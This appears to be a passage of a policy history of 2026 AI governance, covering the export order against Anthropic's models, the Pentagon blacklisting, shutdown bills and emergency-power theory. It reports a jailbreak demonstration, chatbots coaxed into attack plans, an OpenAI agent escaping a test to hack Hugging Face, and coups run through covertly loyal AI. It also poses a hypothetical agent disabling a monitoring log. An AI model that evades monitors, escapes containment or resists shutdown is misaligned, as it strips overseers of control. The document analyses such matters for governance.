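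Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how such a seizure of power might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders of past coups needed soldiers to fight and officials to run the state, and some of those people could refuse. AI systems that could do their work would make their cooperation unnecessary. The paper describes three ways to exploit this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI openly loyal to him, a developer could give widely used systems a hidden loyalty, or a small group could keep the strongest systems for itself and use them to plan a coup.

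The cases in this history strengthen the argument. British councils could stop the Hard Rock exercise and American hospitals could turn down the Pentagon because each programme needed their help. A government with obedient AI could run such programmes without that help.

The three researchers propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties. They also propose that no person or office have sole access to the most powerful systems. These rules would bind companies and governments but require nothing of the public. They would also limit any authority that enforced a ban on AI, because that authority, like a company, could misuse the inspectors and chips it controlled. The danger of an AI coup is therefore a reason to regulate AI, but a poor reason to give one institution control of all of it.

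### Which parts of the analogy survive

How much risk to accept from a remedy depends on whether societies could recover from AI's first serious failure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect advanced AI to transform society, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against AI's dangers, centred on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. If they are right, the second premise is much weaker, because legislatures and courts would have time to learn from smaller failures.

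Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will be much cheaper than the defences against them. They add that AI might be able to attack power grids and hospitals before anyone had secured them, and that humanity could not recover from extinction. This is a real difference from the earlier cases, since India and China were able to correct their population policies after terrible harm, but it does not justify every preventive measure. Better security for hospitals and power grids would help whichever side is right, whereas a worldwide ban on research is justified only if the danger is severe and the ban would work.

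The comparison with eugenics fails for a ban on training large models, because the ban would first restrict some of the richest companies in the world, and governments could lift it if the warning proved wrong. Bostrom's surveillance proposal is much closer to the old pattern, since everyone would have to submit to it and he expected that the system, once established, might be hard to control. The treaty falls between the two, because enforcing it could mean imprisoning a researcher or launching an air strike on a country that never joined.

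A less obvious resemblance is in how the restrictions would end. The officials who ran China's one-child policy had their own reasons to keep it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban on superintelligence after alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, have had years of success and agree on methods that work. Those researchers would be judging their own field, and many might owe their jobs to the ban. If they said the problem was still unsolved, few outsiders would know enough to contradict them.

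## Power over frontier AI in 2026: government orders, bills and company decisions

No government had adopted a treaty like MIRI's by December 2026, but the United States had forced two frontier models out of use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with its models. In the autumn, American legislators and Californian officials drafted formal powers to stop dangerous AI. Companies still made most safety decisions themselves.

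### Eighteen days in June

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, and the company kept it from the general public. The law firm HSF Kramer describes Fable 5, released a few days before the order, as essentially Mythos with safeguards added for public use. The safeguards were supposed to block uses such as cyberattacks.

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access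 After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

### Export law as an off switch

The government did not publish its legal basis at first. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) worked out the likely basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He is a law professor who had filed a brief for Anthropic in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, but he found the government's authority plausible here.

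Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company exports sensitive technology. Releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can add a control by publishing a rule and inviting comments, which takes time, or it can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

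Export law most clearly covers a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, because anyone with enough computing power could use them to run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, only answers from its servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some researchers who might be needed to fix the flaw. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might also count as controlled technology.

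A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software on American servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to such use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law.

Anthropic would have struggled to test these questions in court. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the statute under which companies usually ask judges to review an agency's reasoning. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers. Defying the order would have been more dangerous, since executives could have faced up to twenty years in prison for a wilful breach of export law. The order also shut people out because of their nationality. One customer, the legal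 technology company Legion, sued over the order after its staff in Canada lost access.

### Two accounts of one flaw

The government acted because someone had found a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it could help make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

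The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House himself.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few known, minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that outside testers, including the American and British governments, had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, but the company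 admitted that somebody probably would eventually.

Both accounts could describe the same demonstration, because a model that finds a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. The comparison with other models matters more, because if GPT-5.5 could do the same work, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and by its account the government had given it only verbal evidence, so the two sides had no agreed finding.

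The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Officials may have sincerely feared the jailbreak, but nobody could show that they would have sent another company the same letter.

Rozenshtein's main objection was that the order was "a standardless export letter", issued on disputed technical facts and amid personal conflicts. No published rule set out how dangerous a model must be before the government could stop it, who had to test it, or what evidence the company was entitled to see. He wanted Congress to set the standards and define a process.

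Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer doubts that companies can treat the review as voluntary if refusing it might bring an export letter. Anthropic received its letter even though it had given officials an early look at the model.

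On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would let the government block models that outside testers found too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Two days later officials stopped his company's models without any such law. Yann LeCun, a former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and thought Amodei had got what he deserved. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, agreed that Anthropic had invited controls but saw the order as a serious escalation in political control of computing. Amodei had helped to raise an alarm but could not choose how the government responded, like the physicists who warned President Roosevelt about nuclear fission.

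The order also carried a response risk, because friendly governments that were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their critical systems lost access to it overnight. A week earlier, Trump had instructed his national security officials to ensure that no supplier could disable AI that American missions depended on.

### Blacklisted for setting limits

The February dispute began because Anthropic thought two uses of its model were too dangerous and refused to allow them, and the Pentagon then treated that refusal as a danger.

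The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that in the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could attack people without a human making the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

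On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. He said he might instead use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

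The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, because the law requires no bad motive |
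| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes, it retaliated against criticism | No |
| Position in November | Ruling in effect | Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had dropped its central claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the military installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its only remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, because it had threatened to force the company to keep supplying Claude and continued negotiating with it afterwards. She also found that Anthropic should have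 had a chance to respond before the government acted.

The Washington court gave the Pentagon's judgement more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses they considered necessary and permitted by the contract, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The outcome depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilful control, whatever the motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at deceitful sabotage. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront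 enforcement of restrictions".

CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the government could now treat any supplier as a security risk because of ordinary licence terms. Thayer (2026), who supported the government with a brief, makes the best argument for its side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a military that depends on a company's AI cannot plan operations if the company reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, as Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why a defence contractor should have to stop using Claude for civilian work.

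Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

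The defence secretary judged the danger, and Anthropic could contest his judgement only after he had acted. As a firm, Anthropic was far better placed to resist than the patients in Virginia. Carrie Buck's lawyer was secretly helping her opponents, whereas Anthropic chose its own lawyers. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Even so, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's needs in wartime than to financial harm to one company.

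The designation also weakens a safeguard that worked in the 1980s, when British councils and American hospitals refused to take part in plans for nuclear war. If a government can blacklist a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance, other companies will be more willing to help.

### What legislators want

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Fortune's "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'" (2026) reports that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before releasing an advanced system. The bill would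 coerce individuals as well as regulate firms, since some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it, and it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump opposes such limits. He told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins", and that America was far ahead of China. Some people in the industry object to an American pause without an international agreement, although the bill would also direct officials to seek such an agreement.

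The definitions in Casar and Sanders's bill to ban AI "superintelligence" would give the new department wide discretion. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Some existing models have deceived users. Read literally, the bill could outlaw systems that millions of people use, and officials would have to decide which ones to leave alone.

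Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Like the biologists of 1974, they asked for limits on their own field. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that shares the sponsors' fears, wanted a more measured approach. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argued that governments should not wait for another "warning shot".

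Other proposals would give the job of judging danger to different people. None had become law by the end of November. The table draws partly on the summaries in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would judge the danger | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill | A new federal department, advised by a scientific board | Federal approval before release |
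| Bill by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Testers assigned by the government | Checks before release or broad internal use |
| Senator Kelly's framework | Technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies | Safeguards matched to set levels of hazard |
| Report for California's governor | Auditors licensed by the state | Continuous oversight of the largest companies |

The Californian report, written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, recommends that companies prove they can shut down their models and that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down. The recommendations are not yet binding. But Newsom had already signed an order in September to speed up an existing state law on independent oversight of AI companies, so California has begun to build part of the system.

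Congress is also considering an AI Kill Switch Act. In Britain, the proposed shutdown power is in an amendment, so ministers will gain it only if Parliament accepts the amendment and passes the bill. They already have general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which might cover a disaster caused by AI. Regulations under that Act lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case. A special power over AI without a similar check would be a step backwards.

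### Emergency powers too soon, or laws too late

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier 2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen 2026) adds that lawmakers who want shutdown powers have not made clear who could use them, what they would switch off, or when. It cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. An official who invoked emergency powers against AI could therefore expect the public to be receptive.

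Frazier's concern has a precedent in the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which allowed emergency powers when officials merely anticipated an attack. But to prevent a catastrophe, officials have to act beforehand on evidence of danger, such as a failed test, so the law must specify what evidence is enough. Limiting emergency powers would also not have prevented the June shutdown, because the Commerce Department used ordinary export law, which did not require anyone to declare an emergency.

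Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador who now campaigns for AI regulation, thinks democratic government is moving far too slowly. She reports that federal investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce usable plans for bombing a target and sabotaging the power grid, each in under 12 hours. The government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the Food and Drug Administration's $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs. The centre's tests are secret, and companies can decline to take part. She also argues that companies have broken a series of promises to regulate themselves.

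The Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so a new expert agency could not count on independence from the White House. Kornbluh therefore wants Congress to limit officials' discretion by writing specific duties and deadlines into the law, with default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce these requirements.

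Her proposals address some of Frazier's worry, because precise duties leave less room for improvised orders. The June episode supports both her view and Frazier's. Congress had passed no law on dangerous models, and officials then stopped two models on 90 minutes' notice.

The evidence for urgency is stronger for some measures than for others. The investigators' results are a good reason to require testing and better safeguards against misuse. They provide less evidence about whether AI might escape human control, the main danger the Sanders and Casar bill is meant to prevent.

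### When companies judge their own models

Without a binding law, a company's executives and researchers decide when a model is safe enough to build or release. At the end of November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as a sequel to one from September. Its main announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

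In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both claims can be true, because one company may lose its lead in six weeks while its competitors continue. By contrast, every laboratory in the field observed the 1974 pause on gene splicing.

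Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He wants research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement.

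Anthropic's delay coerced nobody, but people outside the company could not check or contest the judgement behind it. Anthropic could also end the delay whenever it liked, and it has strong commercial reasons to do so. It warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Amodei's own proposals for legislation would reduce the need to take the company's judgement on trust. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they include outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

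Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

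Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from criminals who might misuse the models, but Anthropic itself pointed out that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe. Restricting the models to internal use would give a few people sole use of the most powerful AI, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Outsiders would find it harder to object, because they might not know what the models could do.

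Employees can warn outsiders only if they are free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

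The messages to METR and OpenAI's written policies would be the best evidence of who is right. A company can legitimately protect some information, such as details of a security weakness that could help an attacker. But OpenAI investigated the dispute itself and decided the penalty, which was the loss of a job and involved no government compulsion.

The dismissals could still discourage other employees from speaking, as the three researchers feared. Alfred Tredgold, the psychiatrist who called the Eugenics Society's estimate absurd, knew the patients and did not work for the Society. But the people who know most about an unreleased AI model usually work for the company that built it.

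## Testing the safeguards, with a proposed AI shutdown law as the example

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the federal government order a company to shut down an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill sets out its procedure in enough detail to check it against the safeguards that held or failed in earlier cases.

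### Eight safeguards in six cases

"Present" in this table means that a safeguard existed in a case where nobody coerced the public, so the safeguard had no such coercion to stop.

| Safeguard | Virginia's sterilisation law | American Cold War emergency plans | India's Emergency | China's one-child policy | Gene-splicing rules | CFC limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger outsiders can check | Absent: a superintendent's opinion | Weak: an attack "anticipated" | Absent: "internal disturbance" | Absent: a chosen population target | Present: listed types of experiment | Present: ozone measurements |
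| A fact-finder separate from the power-holder | Failed: courts relied on the superintendent | Absent: the FBI chose the names | Absent: ministers judged the danger | Absent: officials assessed their own programme | Present: Cambridge's citizen board | Present: international panels |
| A hearing with a real opponent | Failed: a lawyer helping the other side | Failed: officials planned to bypass it | Failed: the Supreme Court ruled it out | Absent | Present: scientists on both sides | Present: manufacturers disputed the science |
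| A vote or voice for those affected | Absent: patients had no say | Held: former internees won repeal | Held: the 1977 election | Absent: families could only evade | Present: residents and councillors | Present: treaty negotiations |
| A time limit | Absent | Held late: a sunset in 1974 | Failed: Parliament postponed elections | Failed: a promise that did not bind | Present: a six-month local moratorium | Absent, but with regular reviews |
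| Published reasons | Failed: an opinion built on bad evidence | Absent: secret lists and orders | Absent: a censored press | Partial: forecasts only | Present: public proposals | Present: public reports |
| Protected dissent | Failed: one silent dissent | Failed: a critic lost his job | Failed: a judge lost promotion | Failed: officials ignored critics | Present: open disagreement | Present: open disagreement |
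| Repair | Late: payments from 2015 | Untested: no detentions | Partial: a stronger constitution | Late: a change of policy | Untested | Untested |

We cannot tell from six cases which of the eight safeguards were effective, because they tend to appear together. The rules on gene splicing and CFCs had most of the safeguards and China had almost none, but laboratories and chemical companies could also defend themselves in ways that Chinese villagers could not. Comparisons within one country are more informative.

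The best of these concerns the hearing. Nannie Mallory's father hired his own lawyer and got her out of Virginia's Colony before she was sterilized, whereas Carrie Buck's lawyer was helping her opponents. This is moderate evidence that a real opponent at the hearing protects people, because officials had also broken the rules when they committed Nannie, and that may have helped get her released.

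The evidence that a vote protects people is strong when a programme threatens much of the electorate, since Indian voters stopped mass forced sterilisation in 1977. But the evidence suggests that a vote does not protect small groups, since Virginia's elected legislature passed its sterilisation law with only two votes against.

The historical cases give moderate support for a separate fact-finder. Doctors outside the Eugenics Society discredited its main estimate. Virginia's appeal judges were also outsiders, but they still accepted the superintendent's account, so a fact-finder needs its own evidence. The support for a checkable trigger is weaker. India has had no national emergency since 1978, when it replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring one, but perhaps no later government wanted to.

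Time limits have a clearer record of failure than of success. Presidents have kept one American emergency going since 1979 by renewing it each year, and none of the six cases tested a strict limit while a catastrophe was still under way. Publishing reasons did little by itself, as Justice Holmes's published opinion shows, but nobody can challenge reasons that are kept secret. Protected dissent has the weakest evidence. Justice Khanna's dissent freed no one in 1976, although Parliament later adopted his view. Survivors have received compensation decades late, and little evidence suggests that the prospect of paying it restrained any official.

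### Ackerman: emergencies that become harder to renew

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) designed a state of emergency that needs more support to continue the longer it lasts. He was writing after the attacks of September 2001, when the American government was detaining suspects as if they were enemy soldiers. He objected that a war on terrorism has no end, so the detentions could continue indefinitely. But he thought a government had to act visibly after an attack to calm the public, and he accepted letting it briefly detain suspects without the usual evidence.

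Under Ackerman's scheme, the executive may act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension needs 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. In a chamber of 100 members, 41 opponents could end the emergency at the second vote, 31 at the third and 21 from the fourth onwards. Ackerman expected some members to vote for the emergency at first and then find it easier to oppose because they had already shown that they took the threat seriously.

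A government that needs more votes each time it extends an emergency has a growing reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document, and would forbid censorship. Agencies would compensate innocent detainees from their own budgets, so that mistaken detentions cost them money. The United States did not compensate Japanese Americans for their wartime internment until 1988. Ackerman calculates that the $20,000 paid to each survivor came to $3.36 per day of a two-year confinement, after allowing for interest.

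He insisted on an actual attack as the trigger because everyone can see that an attack has happened, while security services always have some secret report of danger that outsiders cannot check. Judges would mostly leave the first declaration to the legislature and concentrate on enforcing the end date. If the law required 80 votes and the government won only 75, a court could rule against the government without judging the danger.

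South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a 60 per cent majority for later extensions. At the election before Ackerman wrote, the ruling party had won 266 of the 400 seats, enough to extend an emergency by itself. Ackerman's steeper steps would have made it much harder to keep America's 1979 emergency going. They would not have saved Carrie Buck, because almost the whole legislature supported her opponents. In India, where police had arrested opposition leaders, the steps would have worked only alongside his ban on political repression.

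Ackerman designed these safeguards for attacks that a government would survive. He conceded that unlimited power might be a plausible response to a threat to the state's existence, and people who fear extinction from AI could claim that exception. Letting 21 senators end a shutdown could indeed be disastrous if an AI system were still out of control. But officials could claim that danger in almost any incident, so a law should make them prove it before freeing them from the ordinary limits.

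### Floyd: when a measure is allowed and when it is required

A large majority can approve a useless or cruel measure. Rita Floyd's conditions for just securitisation apply to the measure itself. The threat must be real, the motive must be sincere, the expected good must be greater than the harm, and the measure must be more likely to succeed than gentler ones.

These conditions determine when a government may act. Floyd, in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, considers when it must, and replaces the forecast of success with a last resort. Gentler measures have to have been tried at least once and to have failed:

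duty to act = just cause + right intention + proportionality + last resort

She makes an exception where the evidence is already clear. A government facing incoming ballistic missiles need not try diplomacy before it shoots them down.

Floyd argues that a measure can be the best available and still be optional, because forecasts about untried alternatives are uncertain and, until better evidence exists, there is value in leaving the choice to the people responsible. Trying the alternatives supplies that evidence and may solve part of the problem. The philosopher Helen Frowe takes a stricter view. She thinks a bystander who can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one must do so, unless it would seriously damage the bystander's own life. Floyd answers that this example leaves out any gentler option.

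Applied to AI, the test would permit an immediate shutdown if officials had good evidence that a shutdown would work better than disabling one function or suspending one customer. The test would require a shutdown only if those steps had failed or plainly could not work.

The test's weakness is that nobody in particular has to apply it. Albert Priddy, the superintendent who petitioned to sterilise Carrie Buck, could easily have claimed to meet every condition. Ackerman proposes people who could check such claims, and they should ask the questions Floyd sets out.

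### The bill, clause by clause

Lieu's office released a draft, dated 13 July, of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The draft gives power to the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

**Who it covers.** The bill applies to AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. But the Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year, and may weigh any factor he or she considers relevant. Only personal, academic and non-commercial use is permanently exempt. The Secretary could therefore widen the law's coverage, much as the FBI's secret index expanded because the officials who used it also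 set its criteria.

Companies must keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts, and must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary must consider graded responses, from slowing a system to shutting it down, when writing the detailed rules.

**What counts as an incident.** There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
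- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second trigger is a good one because outsiders can count deaths and estimate damage. The fourth requires no harm. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system gaining access to its own weights, but an office assistant that deleted files to free up space might also qualify. Concealment is hard to judge too, because investigators would have to decide what a machine intended.

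The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's faults, which makes the trigger too narrow as well as too broad. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to two events, but the bill probably covers neither. The first was the June order against Anthropic. Researchers had demonstrated the flaw behind that order, and no covered incident seems to have occurred. The second was a July breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the test was over by the time the agent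 reached Hugging Face, because it had left its controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

Under Broadband Breakfast's interpretation, the bill would cover only systems that companies offer to others, not the powerful models that some employees want to keep for internal use.

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The order can require a company to suspend a user whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The bill gives that user no right to a hearing or an appeal.

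**Who reviews the order.** The company has 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no standard for judging the Secretary's evidence.

The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. The bill also exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private. The exemption does not cover the Secretary's own reasoning, but the Secretary has no duty to publish it.

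**Enforcement.** The proposed law would let CISA demand documents and sworn testimony and inspect a company's premises. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company would get a hearing before being fined, but not before receiving an emergency order. It would have 30 days to correct trivial or technical breaches without penalty.

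**When it ends.** The proposed law sets no end date for a shutdown order or for the power to issue one. It also has no procedure for lifting an order once the danger has passed.

The bill is still better than the June letter, because it names a trigger, requires proportionality and gives judges a role. Its direct penalties are financial and fall on companies, so by the test used in this history it mostly binds firms. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. But the bill would leave that law in place, and a future administration could still use it to avoid the new limits, much as the Justice Department avoided the 1950 detention law.

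### One order, day by day

Suppose a company earns exactly $500 million a year from an AI agent that maintains computer networks for hospitals. While repairing a server, the agent switches off a monitoring log that was slowing it down, and nobody is hurt.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −15 | The company discovers what the agent did |
| 0 | It reports the incident on the last permitted day. The Secretary consults colleagues, finds a loss of control and orders a complete shutdown |
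| 1 | The company turns the agent off, preserves its weights and records, and warns the hospitals |
| 2 | The company asks the Secretary to reconsider, just before the deadline |
| 7 | The Secretary has not answered, so the request fails |
| 60 | The company's last chance to go to the appeals court |
| About 210 | The court rules, if it takes as long as it did over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic |
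| No fixed day | The Secretary reports to Congress |

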